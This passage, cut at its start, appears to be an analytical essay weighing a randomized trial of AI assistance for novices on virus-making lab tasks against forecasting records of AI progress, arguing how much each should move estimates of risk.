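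The best public evidence on whether such models helped novices came nine months later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet with or without leading AI models. Over eight weeks, they worked on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

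The models included Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters turned off, so the result is some evidence, though weak, that Anthropic had responded to a false alarm. If AI had no effect, the nine successes should have split about evenly between the groups. If it had doubled the odds of success, about six of the nine should have been in the AI group. By a rough calculation, the actual split is about 2.4 times as likely under no effect as under a doubling. Somebody who had thought the two equally likely should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 30%.

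The conclusion is this weak because there were only nine successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results leaned towards a benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in cell culture, 69% against 55%, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis designed after the trial, which combined all the tasks, estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

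The trial also measured the average benefit to novices with four hours of training in using AI. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and a skilled user or a newer model could do better. People designing safeguards against a rare catastrophe have to consider the most capable misusers as well as the average one.

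Even a clear finding of no benefit would not show that the decision was wrong in May 2025, because a precaution should be judged by whether it was worth taking given what the company knew then. The trial is more useful for the next decision, because it gives a reason to lower p for similar novices using similar models.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of AI progress have made the opposite error, underestimating it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did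 so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd explains that at the start of 2025, it was unclear whether the faster pace of 2024 would last or progress would return to the old trend. Todd often forecast a number halfway between the two, which was a sensible response to a signal that might have been a false alarm. The faster trend continued, so these forecasts were too low.

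Cotra had a similar experience in less time. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By 5 March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours. The Opus 4.6 measurement is very uncertain, so it is weak evidence for any particular number, but Cotra also relied on large software projects that AI agents had completed outside METR's tests.

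Some forecasts of AI have instead been too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted very rapid progress. Its co-authors Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The forecasts that were too slow are also not independent failures, because one lasting change of pace can make hundreds of forecasts too slow at once.

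The record is a good reason to raise the base rate for rapid progress on benchmarks, but the same correction may not apply to danger levels. Before the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups and expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear in the completion rates.
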